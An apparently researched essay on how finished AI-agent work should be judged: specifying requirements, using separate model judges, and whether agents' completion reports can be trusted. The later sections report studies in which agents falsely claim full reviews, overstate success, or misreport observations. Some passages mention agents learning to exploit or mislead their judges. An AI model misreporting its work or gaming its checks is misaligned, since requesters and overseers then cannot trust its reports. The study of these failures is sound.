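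They argue that there is no general way to certify that this gap is closed. People can judge a concrete case more easily than they can state the rule they are applying. They also don't know what they have failed to consider. For example, a company may not realise that a person should approve large refunds until an agent has paid one out. Checking every situation the program could meet would require a complete description of the world it runs in. Training a model to predict people's judgements doesn't solve the problem, because the model can match every past judgement and still be wrong about a new case.

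The exceptions are small, closed tasks. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, and one formula gives the right answer for all of them. If correct addition is all anyone wants from the circuit, there is no gap. Most requesters, though, can accept less than certainty. The bakery owner needs a list that is good enough for an ordering page, and she can tolerate a few missing items.

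The database example also weakens the case for letting the requester judge the result. A manager who looked at its benchmark scores would have been delighted. Inspecting finished work reveals only the visible faults, and this one would have appeared when somebody stored real data and failed to get it back. Krentsel and colleagues therefore want people to keep revising the written requirements after release, as evidence comes in from use.

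### Finding out what people want before the work starts

The best reply to these arguments is that people know more than they write, and a good question can bring it out. Researchers were working on this for code before agents became common. A system called TiCoder has a language model write several programs and tests for a request, then runs every test on every program. It picks a test on which the programs disagree and asks the user whether the result is what they want. If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, some programs will keep duplicates and others will drop them. The user sees one small example and answers yes or no, and TiCoder discards the programs that don't fit. The user can also answer that the input should never occur.

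TiCoder usually needs few questions to find a test that matches the intended behaviour. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) reports results on MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short programming problems. TiCoder's first proposed test matched the intended behaviour for 61% of the problems in MBPP and 73% in HumanEval. Within ten questions, it had found a matching test for 87% and 96%. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) added a study with people. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), which summarises that study, 15 professional developers were about twice as likely to judge correctly whether AI-written code was right when they used TiCoder, and they found the work less mentally demanding.

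These are good results for problems that were a few lines long and had a settled right answer. The method relies on disagreement among the candidate programs, so it can't expose something that all of them miss. It also partly supports the case for letting the requester judge the result, because it gets people to say what they want by showing them smaller results much earlier.

Newer systems extend the idea to longer jobs, with less evidence so far. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Yuma, a tool that turns a user's request into a detailed specification and a proposed design, which the user inspects and corrects before anything is built. Yuma's evaluation doesn't establish how complete the resulting requirements are. *Morae* (2025) presents an agent that operates software for a user and pauses when it reaches a choice the user should make. For agents that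 research a topic, *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) proposes asking users to approve the criteria at the start and letting them revisit the criteria after reading the report. The paper doesn't test this proposal, and it notes that reviewing criteria takes time, especially for people who don't know the subject.

An agent that asked about everything would be as tiresome as having no agent. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that an agent ask when two plausible readings of the request would lead to different behaviour, or when earlier answers do not cover a new case, such as the first refund of over $1,000 after thousands below $100. If nobody is there to answer, the agent should stick to actions it can undo.

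Asking the requester questions doesn't help when the requester doesn't know the answers. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark around such cases. In their example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, so an agent that does exactly as asked will charge customers twice. The benchmark has 64 tasks in software and research, each with five requirements that the agent could discover from the project's files or by running experiments. The opening instruction never covered more than two of the five. Agents could question a simulated user, who knew only part of what was needed. They could submit work up to four times, and after each failure the user described a visible consequence, such as a double charge.

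The table gives the share of tasks in which four of the models met all five requirements.

| Model | Full instruction, one attempt | Partial instruction, first attempt | Partial instruction, after up to four attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |

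Across the eight strongest models, the partial instruction lowered the first-attempt success rate by 53 to 67 percentage points. Having the agent write a plan first did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tested with this method, because the agents tended to stop exploring too soon and then carried out an incomplete plan. Feedback on the results helped considerably, but slowly. The models fixed 45% of the reported problems by the next submission and another 15% by the one after, but missed the other 40% both times. They often fixed the case the user had complained about without fixing the underlying rule.

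On this benchmark, a complete specification works better than four rounds of reviewing the result and saying what is wrong with it. But the comparison favors specifications, because the researchers had fixed the five requirements in advance and could write them all down. A requester who is still working out what she wants can't write a complete specification.

Models also do worse when the requester changes her mind during the task. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same final tasks both directly and through conversations in which the user revised and withdrew requirements. The models got 58% to 64% of the tasks fully right when the tasks were stated directly, but only 18% to 26% in the conversations with the most revisions. Equally long conversations without revisions lowered scores only slightly, so length was not the main cause.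 The models kept acting on requirements that the user had dropped. After several rounds of corrections, a requester will probably get a better result by writing out everything she now wants in one place than by sending another correction.

Both of these benchmarks used simulated users, who can be too easy to please. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user who requested a YouTube channel package with a logo and a banner. It responded about as warmly to an agent that delivered only prompts for making the images as to one that delivered the image files. Results from simulated users are better evidence of how agents handle feedback than of how real people would judge the work.

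### Which parts of the bakery page each side wins

Fixing the condition in advance is clearly better for the inbox. The owner knows what she wants, and seeing the page won't change that or tell her whether an order has arrived.

For the two-day rule, asking the owner first works better. She can choose between 48 hours and two calendar days as soon as someone asks her, without seeing a finished page. An agent that builds the page first wastes its time if it guesses wrong.

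The shop owner should judge how her page looks. The agent can start from her photographs and the colours of her shop sign, and two or three quick sketches would show her most of what she needs to see before it builds the full page. If the finished page meets every condition on her list but looks like a bank's, she has a good reason to reject it, though she should have asked for the sketches.

Some requirements never get written down. The owner can fairly reject a page that shows one customer's telephone number to another, because any competent web designer would know to avoid that. The need for a limit on orders is harder to notice. She wouldn't see it from her list or from looking at the empty page, and she may find out only when thirty people order cakes for the same Saturday morning.

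## The case for an independent judge

When the bakery page is ready, neither the agent nor the owner is a neutral judge. The agent has done the work and tends to report success, sometimes even when the record of its own run shows otherwise. The owner may want to reject a good page because she has overspent this month or hopes for a free redesign. If she pays only for a page she accepts, the provider benefits when she accepts it, and rejecting it may save her money. Someone with no stake in the decision can give a verdict that both sides have reason to trust, which is partly why building contracts often leave such decisions to an architect.

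An agent can also misjudge its work in good faith. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) point out in *Outcomes*, a guide to one of Anthropic's grading tools, that even an agent that knows the criteria will report a pass whenever it believes it has passed. It won't reopen a web page it has already cited, so it won't notice that the quotation it remembers differs slightly from the original. The owner can't tell by looking whether her page exposes customers' telephone numbers, but an outside web developer could test for it.

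### Who decides in current coding tools

OpenAI and Anthropic released similar commands called /goal within days of each other in spring 2026. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that the interesting difference between them was what decides when the work is done. He favours a separate judge because "the model doing the work is the worst judge of whether it's done."

Anthropic uses one. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a Claude Code user types a condition of up to 4,000 characters, and Claude starts work on it immediately. After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default one from Anthropic's Haiku series. That model returns one of three verdicts, with a short reason:

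- **Not yet met.** Claude takes another turn, with the reason as guidance.
- **Met.** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- **Impossible.** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as failed.

If Claude answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using any tools, the loop stops and the user takes over.

The evaluator doesn't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to name one measurable result and say how Claude should prove it in the conversation. The bakery owner could require Claude to place a test order and print the email that arrives. But if Claude printed an email from a test mailbox and said it came from the shop's inbox, the evaluator couldn't open that inbox to check. A user who wants a firmer check can have Claude Code run a script whenever Claude tries to stop.

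OpenAI lets the working agent, Codex, decide whether its task is complete. As of July 2026, OpenAI's *Prompting* still described the text of the goal as both the opening instruction and the criterion Codex uses for that decision. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) adds that Codex marks a goal as achieved only after a completion audit, but Codex carries out that audit itself. Codex also stops if something blocks it or, according to *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026), if it uses up its token budget.

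Google's Antigravity also has a /goal command. According to Aha! Mind's *Subagents, Hooks, Scheduled Tasks, Agent Management, Voice, and Much More*, a repost of Google's announcement, the agent approves its own plan, asks no questions and returns once it determines that the task is complete. The user gets more to inspect afterwards, as Google presents screenshots, browser recordings and written walkthroughs as proof of the agent's work. When the developer geshan (2026) used the command to add a "last updated" date to a blog, the agent worked for about eight minutes, tested the page in a browser and left a walkthrough with screenshots. These help a user judge the work, but the agent chose which screenshots to take.

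Both companies let users add a separate check. Google's Antigravity can run a user's script when the agent tries to stop. *Conductor Update* (Aitbayev, Shanware and Kornder, 2026) announced automated reviews of finished work for Gemini CLI, another Google coding tool. Claude Code's /goal differs by including a separate judge by default.

Other developers' versions give the judge different amounts of evidence. The judge in Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* checks the agent's last response. The one in OpenHands' *Goal Completion Loop* searches the transcript for file contents, command output and test results, and the loop continues if the judge's verdict is unreadable. Mastra lets developers give the judge read-only tools to inspect the work directly. Strands Agents can replace the judge with an ordinary program, which is enough to check a word count or run a test suite.

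| Tool | Who decides | Evidence for the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex /goal | The working agent | Its own audit |
| Antigravity /goal | The working agent | Its own tests |
| Hermes /goal (Nous Research) | A separate model | The agent's last response |
| Claude Code /goal | A separate small model | The conversation |
| OpenHands /goal | A second model | The transcript |
| Mastra goals | A judge model | The agent's text and, optionally, read-only tools |

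### A grader that opens the files

Anthropic's Outcomes feature, for agents that run on its servers, uses a separate grader to judge the work. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the user must supply a rubric, a list of criteria that the grader scores one by one. The grader has the same model and tools as the working agent but starts with a fresh context that excludes the agent's reasoning. If the work fails a criterion, the agent receives the grader's explanation and tries again, up to three times by default.

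Nowicki and Bhat had an agent write a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The grader rejected the first draft because it gave no figure for demand charges, the fees a station pays for its peak electricity use, and cited a news article for a charging company's losses. The second draft cited a press release the company had filed with the US financial regulator. The grader rejected this draft too, because the rubric required an annual or quarterly report. It accepted the third draft about 13 minutes after the start.

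The accepted brief was still faulty because it gave the company's loss for 2024, when the rubric required the most recent annual or quarterly report. The run took place in May 2026, and US listed companies report every quarter, so newer figures should have been available. The grader distinguished a press release from an annual report, a difference the rubric explained at length, but missed the recency requirement, which the rubric mentioned in passing.

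Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders approve everything by default. A grader told to check that a brief covers demand charges can find a paragraph on the subject and pass it without opening a source. If the grader is told to find a dollar figure or a share of operating costs, it has to produce evidence. Nowicki and Bhat prefer strict graders because excessive strictness adds a round of revision, while leniency ends the process with the bad version in place. This reasoning holds only if the agent can satisfy the stricter demand. Otherwise the requester ends up with repeated revisions of work that was already good.

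### A receipt for every criterion

Some faults are invisible in the finished files. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a judge called Sauron that examines the final state of the files and records as well as the transcript. In their example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies that it has updated the report. The transcript of its work contains 51 events, and the rubric has 30 criteria, including these:

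| Criterion | Evidence | Finding | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The stored savings goal is $20,000 | Final state | The stored value is $20,000 | Met |
| The Amazon total in the report matches the account data | Final state and transcript | The report has $1,147, but the account data shows $1,832.48 | Unmet |
| The agent looked at the Chase bank account before reporting the total | Transcript | The lookup came first | Met |

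Someone who read only the saved report would have no reason to doubt the Amazon total, but the transcript shows that the agent retrieved a figure $685.48 higher.

To reach each verdict, Sauron first has an investigating model search the records and propose a claim, citing the exact place that supports it. If the claim is a plain value, such as the $20,000, a program compares it with the stored value. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model call receives only the claim and the cited passage, so that the investigator's reasoning can't influence it. When the investigator claimed that the agent had emailed the report, Sauron couldn't retrieve the cited source, so it rejected the claim.

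A last step accepts the verdict only if the verified claims support it. Sauron then issues a receipt that lists those claims and where each one came from, so the user can look up the two Amazon figures without reading all 51 events. Sauron has no "not determined" verdict, so a criterion it cannot settle counts as unmet, with a note for a human to review.

### How often model judges are wrong

Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with four other judges on 100 personal-assistant tasks carried out by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. People had already marked 2,586 criteria as met or unmet, about 30% of them unmet. All five judges ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the criteria Sauron marked unmet, people had also marked 94% unmet, and Sauron found 97% of the criteria that people had marked unmet. The F1 score in the table combines these two measures, and a perfect score is 1.

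A second test used 637 pairs of runs. One run in each pair contained a planted fault, such as a fabricated claim, and the other was clean.

| Judge | Evidence available | F1 against human labels | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sauron | Final state and transcript | 0.96 | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf, with transcript | Final state and transcript | not reported | 74% | 7% |
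| Archipelago | Changes in state | 0.92 | 58% | 50% |
| Autorubric | Agent's response | 0.65 | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, with transcript | Agent's response and transcript | not reported | 84% | 13% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and transcript | 0.52 | 78% | 42% |

Gandalf and Archipelago matched human judgments well on ordinary work but did little better than chance on planted faults, so a judge that agrees with people on ordinary work can still be easy to fool. Autorubric, which was given only the agent's response, flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones.

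Adding the transcript helped with some faults but not all. Some runs contained silent write failures, in which an agent's action changes nothing, as when the file in Orzechowski and colleagues' task never reached the storage site. Even with the transcript, Gandalf and Autorubric flagged the clean versions of these runs more often than the faulty ones. Sauron separated the faulty runs from the clean ones perfectly, as did Archipelago, which looks for changes in the state.

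Sauron disagreed with the human labels on only 65 of the 2,586 criteria, or 2.5%. That rate is still high for a requester who needs every criterion to hold. If the 65 disagreements fell at random across the 100 tasks, about half the tasks would have none.

Sauron did much worse on real errors in TRAIL, a collection of 148 transcripts in which people had marked 841 mistakes. On average, it found 73% of the marked places in general assistant tasks and 43% in software repair. It got both the place and the type of error right 44% of the time in assistant tasks and 10% in software repair. The other judges did worse. TRAIL doesn't include the final state, so Sauron had only half its usual evidence, and naming the exact step and type of an error is harder than deciding whether a criterion holds.

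These figures come from the team that built Sauron, most of whom work at Scale AI, and the personal-assistant tasks came from an internal collection. The figures show what a careful judge can do on one kind of work. The error rate depends heavily on the judge and the task. The vision-language judge in *VeriCUA*, for example, passed 28% of bad results on desktop tasks.

Model judges also have biases unrelated to the evidence. Sanayei and colleagues cite earlier findings that a response's length and position can sway a judge, and that language models recognise and favour their own writing. The researchers did not measure that preference. In their main comparison, an OpenAI model judged an Anthropic model's work, so the results don't show how well a model would judge its own.

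### What independence requires

Giving the judge separate evidence has the best support. When Sanayei and colleagues cut off Sauron's access to the transcript, its F1 score fell by 0.15. When they kept the access but stopped verifying the investigator's claims, the score fell by only 0.03. Even an impartial judge is poorly placed to assess the bakery page if it relies only on the agent's account, so it should place its own test order and open the inbox.

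The judge's incentives matter too. In Claude Code's /goal, Anthropic supplies both the worker and, by default, the judge. Each "not yet met" verdict leads to another turn of paid work, so the company has an interest in the outcome, although the judging model itself earns nothing. This conflict of interest hardly matters when a developer wants some tests to pass. In a dispute over a large fee, however, the requester would want a judge that the provider had not chosen, and the provider could reasonably object to one chosen by the requester.

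Training can also undermine a judge when developers use its verdicts to reward agents. Sanayei and colleagues cite research in which agents learned to exploit a judge's errors, earning higher rewards without doing better work. An agent can also mislead the judge with text it writes into its files. Sauron caught simulated cheating, but its developers have not tested it against an agent trained to deceive it.

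A judge with a fresh context doesn't see the agent's reasoning, but it still has any blind spots the two models share. If the agent reads "two days" as two calendar days, a second copy of the same model may well do the same. OpenHands recommends an independent judge, yet its example uses GPT-5.5 for both roles. Using another company's model should reduce the overlap, though models trained on much of the same text will still share some mistakes.

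The value of a panel depends on the same overlap. Suppose three judges each pass 20% of bad pages and the majority decides. If they make their errors independently, and *p* is the chance that one judge passes a bad page, the chance that the panel passes it is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 10.4%.

If the judges are identical and always make the same mistakes, the panel still passes 20% of bad pages. If all three wrongly pass the same 10% of bad pages and their other errors are independent, the panel passes about 13%, and adding more such judges cannot bring that below 10%. Schmalbach's three reviewers were all copies of Sonnet 4.6, so they were closer to one judge asked three times than to a panel.

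### Human experts

Human judgment is the usual standard for measuring model judges, but it is expensive. Sauron cost about $3 per task in the personal-assistant test, where the average task had 26 criteria. If a person needed two minutes per criterion, judging the average task would take 52 minutes and cost $52 at $60 an hour. A panel of three would cost $156, far more than correcting most small web pages is worth. Some proposals for settling disputes over agents' work use panels and bonds, which make more sense for larger sums.

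Experts are also inconsistent, as the Duke researchers were when they scored the same idea twice. Averaging a panel's scores reduces that variation. But if two designers say the bakery page suits the shop and one says it doesn't, a majority vote produces a decision without establishing that the owner should like the page.

Brownell thinks automatic judges work best on jobs whose completion can be verified, such as migrations and fixing broken tests, and wants a human to decide when work calls for design judgement. For the bakery, a model could test the orders and the notice rule, and an outside designer could find text too small to read or a button customers will miss. Neither has more right than the owner to decide what suits her shop, unless she has agreed to accept someone else's taste.

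It makes sense to send experts only the doubtful cases. Sauron's notes on criteria it couldn't settle can help identify these, but they would miss any cases where it was confident and wrong. Checking a random sample of the work it accepted would show how often that happens.

### The judge still needs a criterion

Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 cases in which Sauron disagreed with people. In 62 of them, both sides agreed on what the evidence showed but interpreted the criterion differently, so better evidence would not have settled the dispute. Sauron usually applied the criterion more strictly. In 34 cases, it failed the work over literal wording or a single clause when people thought the work met the criterion overall.

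Sauron's instructions already include rules of interpretation. If a rubric requires negative numbers in brackets and the spreadsheet has none, the criterion counts as met. If a rubric requires totals to agree, the judge must not insist on a particular formula. These rules are reasonable, but Sauron's developers wrote them, and a requester might want others. For example, if the bakery owner requires every cake photograph to have a caption and the agent delivers a page with no photographs, the page would pass under the rule about negative numbers.

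Someone also has to decide which outcomes the success criteria should cover. When the security firm Trail of Bits gave Codex a single goal of finding software bugs and reaching high test coverage, the agent did one far better than the other. The firm's *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) recommends giving each agent one outcome and a file that defines a valid bug. A separate judge could have reported that one of the two outcomes was missing, but not which one mattered more.

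Nowicki and Bhat want the requester to write the criteria beforehand, since they think requesters could have written down most of their feedback before work began. They also suggest giving Claude a good example of the finished product and having it extract the criteria, which they say works better than starting from a blank page. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* suggests talking the project through with Codex and then asking it to set the goal and start. If the requester does this, the agent writes the standard for its own work, and even an outside judge will apply the agent's version of what the requester wanted. The requester should therefore read the goal before the work starts.

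## Can an agent's own report of completion be relied on?

The arguments so far assume that an agent should not decide when its own task is complete. But Codex's /goal command lets it do so, and so does a requester who accepts finished work without looking at it. If agents' reports of completion were accurate, most requesters would need neither a check nor a judge. Several studies from autumn 2026 compared these reports with what the agents had done.

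An agent's report can mislead through an error, an omission or a false statement, none of which requires an intention to deceive. Suppose the bakery page thanks customers for their orders, but the emails never leave the server. The agent makes an error if it sees the thank-you message and concludes that orders are arriving. Its report contains an omission if it tests only the form and says the form works, without mentioning that it never tested the email. It makes a false statement if it says it tested the email when the transcript contains no such test.

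Comparing an agent's report with the transcript exposes false statements and many omissions, but it can miss errors, because the agent may have seen nothing that contradicted its conclusion. If the work has failed, checking the finished work shows that a claim of success is wrong, but not whether the agent made a false statement, left something out or made an error.

### Claims to have read every file

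*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a set of five jobs in which an agent reviews files and writes a short brief. The agents audited a billing service's security, reviewed a company's server set-up, decided whether a payments program was ready for release, checked a collection of mathematical proofs and planned a software team's next few weeks. Each job had between 100 and 519 files, few enough for every proprietary model to take in at once. The instructions asked agents to explain how they had scoped their review and did not encourage them to cheat.

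Before any run, the researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files and recorded every line needed to find them. For example, the billing service stored customers' full card numbers, and someone had switched off the response to a fraud alarm. A model given only the relevant files could find each defect, and stopped reporting it once the researchers had removed it.

Eight proprietary models ran in their own companies' coding tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did every job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, for a total of 1,140 runs.

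The measure of coverage was lenient. A file counted as opened if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file, even if that line came from a search result. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol opened all 240 proofs but read 57% of the lines. It reported having read all 240, and the researchers counted the review as complete.

Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. They admitted this in 152 of those runs, didn't mention it in 213 and falsely claimed a full review in 409. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. Even if agents had claimed a full review in every run where they did open all the files, false claims would have outnumbered true ones by 409 to 366.

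| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Falsely claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |
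| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |

In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it usually did not disclose that it had left material unread. Some reports with this omission contained only true statements. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments program, but did not mention that it had left 85 of them unopened.

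Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the incomplete reviews into the three groups. It was given the agent's brief and the list of opened files, but not the transcript. When the researchers had it judge each review eight times, all eight verdicts matched for 91% of the reviews. Most of the disagreements were about whether a brief had made a false claim or only failed to mention the gap, and both count as misleading. Repeating the judgement tests only whether it is consistent, not whether it is accurate.

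Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the planted defects, while agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%. Agents that skipped files without mentioning it missed 42%. Those that admitted skipping files missed the most, 77%, partly because many of them were checking proofs, where the defects were hard to find. An honest report is therefore not a sign of better work, but it lets the reader know that the work needs another look. All these figures combine easy and hard jobs, so some of the difference between 32% and 58% may come from the jobs rather than the agents' thoroughness.

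Smyth and colleagues also tested whether it helps for the main agent to hand parts of its task to subagents. Six Claude and GPT models did another 1,200 reviews, half with subagents required and half with them forbidden. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files opened from 87% to 97% and the share of defects found from 50% to 70%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600, and misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. A requester is therefore better off with subagents. However, the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 81% to 94%, so a review that remains incomplete is even less likely to come with a warning.

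The researchers developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, and they chose large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews. An agent building a bakery page has far fewer files to read and less reason to skip any.

### Reports from real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) instead studied ordinary work, using SWE-chat, a collection of sessions between developers and coding agents in public software projects. They call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes further than the records support, so the term covers more than overclaims.

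They first sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded. Some fell into more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reports that all changes are in place, but some of the page's controls still work the old way |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent adds four files to a list of six and reports a total of 14 |
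| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent explains that a tool prints no closing message in test mode, but the user has output showing that it does |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reports that a fix is in a set of changes that the project had merged an hour before the fix existed |

In one case of overstated success, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project. The agent merged the code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The user then saw that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent had uploaded the work to the project's main repository, but the pull request drew on the contributor's own copy. The agent needed several more steps to find the mistake and upload the work to the right place.

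In another case, an agent uploaded a fix for a live service and reported that it was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but it had tested the old version, which was still running. The new version had not started. A judge that only looked for passing tests or a successful health check would have accepted both reports. To catch the mistakes, it would have had to check which version and which destination the evidence was about.

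Yang and colleagues then sampled 435 reports regardless of whether anyone had complained. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%) and two or more in 100. A report can contain a wrong number and still describe good work, so the 37% doesn't measure how many tasks were unfinished. The developers in SWE-chat also chose to publish their logs, so sessions whose results they abandoned may be missing.

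Correcting a challenged claim took a median of three more user turns and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent activity. The mean time was nearly 13 minutes because a few cases took much longer.

Software can catch many of these claims before anyone relies on them. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check a report against the transcript, guided by the categories above. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the same model was asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, without the categories, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the list had a "Load more" button. Only FaithDetector flagged the discrepancy.

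The test covered 2,356 claims, and the published rates imply that about 480 were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed roughly 60 of these and wrongly flagged about 40 others. It also can check claims only against the transcript. If the bakery's email service accepts a message and then loses it, the agent's claim that it sent the order may match everything in the transcript.

### Claims of success when the work has failed

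An agent can describe its work accurately and still deliver something useless. In Wang, Qian and colleagues' *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. The builders could practise on a few examples before the researchers tested the results on hidden cases. For two of the three task types, the researchers also compared each builder's final report with its own record.

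Of the 61 builders that wrote a final report, 40 said the work was complete, and 9 of those 40 claims conflicted with the record. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, vouched for the final version of a file without having run that version. Qwen3.6 received feedback that its research agent's citations did not match, and one round later it called the agent complete and validated.

One mismatch looks more like confusion about versions. GPT-5.5 accurately described improvements it had made in the fourth round of its work, but the benchmark had selected the third-round version because it scored higher, so the description didn't match the version delivered.

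Not all of the other 31 claims of completion came with good work. Wang and colleagues counted a claim as contradicted only if the builder's own records showed it was wrong, so an agent's failure on the hidden cases was not enough. Only three of the 50 attempts to build a new agent from scratch scored above 50 out of 100. The records did not contradict 17 of the claims of completion in this group, so at least 14 of those claims came with an agent that scored 50 or less.

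The agents that the builders delivered had the same problem. In a third type of task, builders added features to existing agents, and 33 attempts produced an agent the researchers could run. In 13 of these, the agent reported at least one outcome that its own logs or files contradicted. One reported that it had applied a change exactly once, when it had not applied it at all.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims of success with physical outcomes. Models wrote code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking objects or handing them over. To finish, the agent had to state whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program checked the outcome. The table covers three combinations of a model and the software that runs it, each with 75 attempts.

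| Agent | Attempts that succeeded | Claims of success | False claims of success | False share of success claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 55 | 57 | 3 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own software | 37 | 49 | 13 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 34 | 41 | 11 | 27% |

The result for GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in OverclaimBench, is encouraging, but it includes only 20 failed attempts. The model's success claims were reliable partly because it usually succeeded. It claimed success in 98% of its successful attempts and 15% of its failed ones. If those rates held on tasks it solved only 20% of the time, 38% of its success claims would be false.

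These agents had to judge from camera images and contact readings whether an object was in the right place. Many of the false claims may therefore be honest mistakes, but the design provides no way to tell which ones are. Some failed attempts ended without any claim because the agent ran out of time or tool calls.

### When an agent admits that it has not finished

Admissions of failure have been much more reliable. In *AgentSWE*, 21 builders admitted that their work had partly or wholly failed, and the records contradicted none of them. The three agents in the table above reported failure 42 times and were right 40 times. These samples are small, however. Even if 13% of such admissions were false, a sample of 21 would have about a 5% chance of including no false ones.

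Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards reports that look successful, which would explain this difference. Such training would give an agent little reason to invent a failure. An admission of failure is therefore usually enough reason for a requester to send the work back or try another agent without a separate check first.

An agent that admits its work is incomplete may still leave things out of its report. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read only 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the unread ones the main gap. It had found two of the three planted defects, but the requester could not tell from the report how many defects remained.

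Asking agents to report the limitations of their work helps somewhat, as it did in Schmalbach's pilot. But the OverclaimBench instructions also asked agents to describe the scope of their reviews, and most agents that left files unopened still gave a misleading account.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Digital Applied (2026) describes a test from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, a document covering a model's abilities and safety test results. In the test, a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

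That is a large improvement, yet Fable 5 misled readers in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The evaluations probably measure different things. A model can see a failing test when it writes its summary, but an agent reviewing hundreds of files has to work out which ones it never opened. Anthropic also acknowledges, as Smyth and colleagues note, that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

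Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. To reduce false claims by an earlier model, o3, OpenAI had trained it on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled readers in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six further incidents of models hiding mistakes and making up data in September 2026. Such disclosures show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often.

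Newer models are not always more honest. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complied when told in a system prompt to assert things it knew to be false. A system prompt contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. For the bakery page, those instructions would come from the provider, and the owner might never see them.

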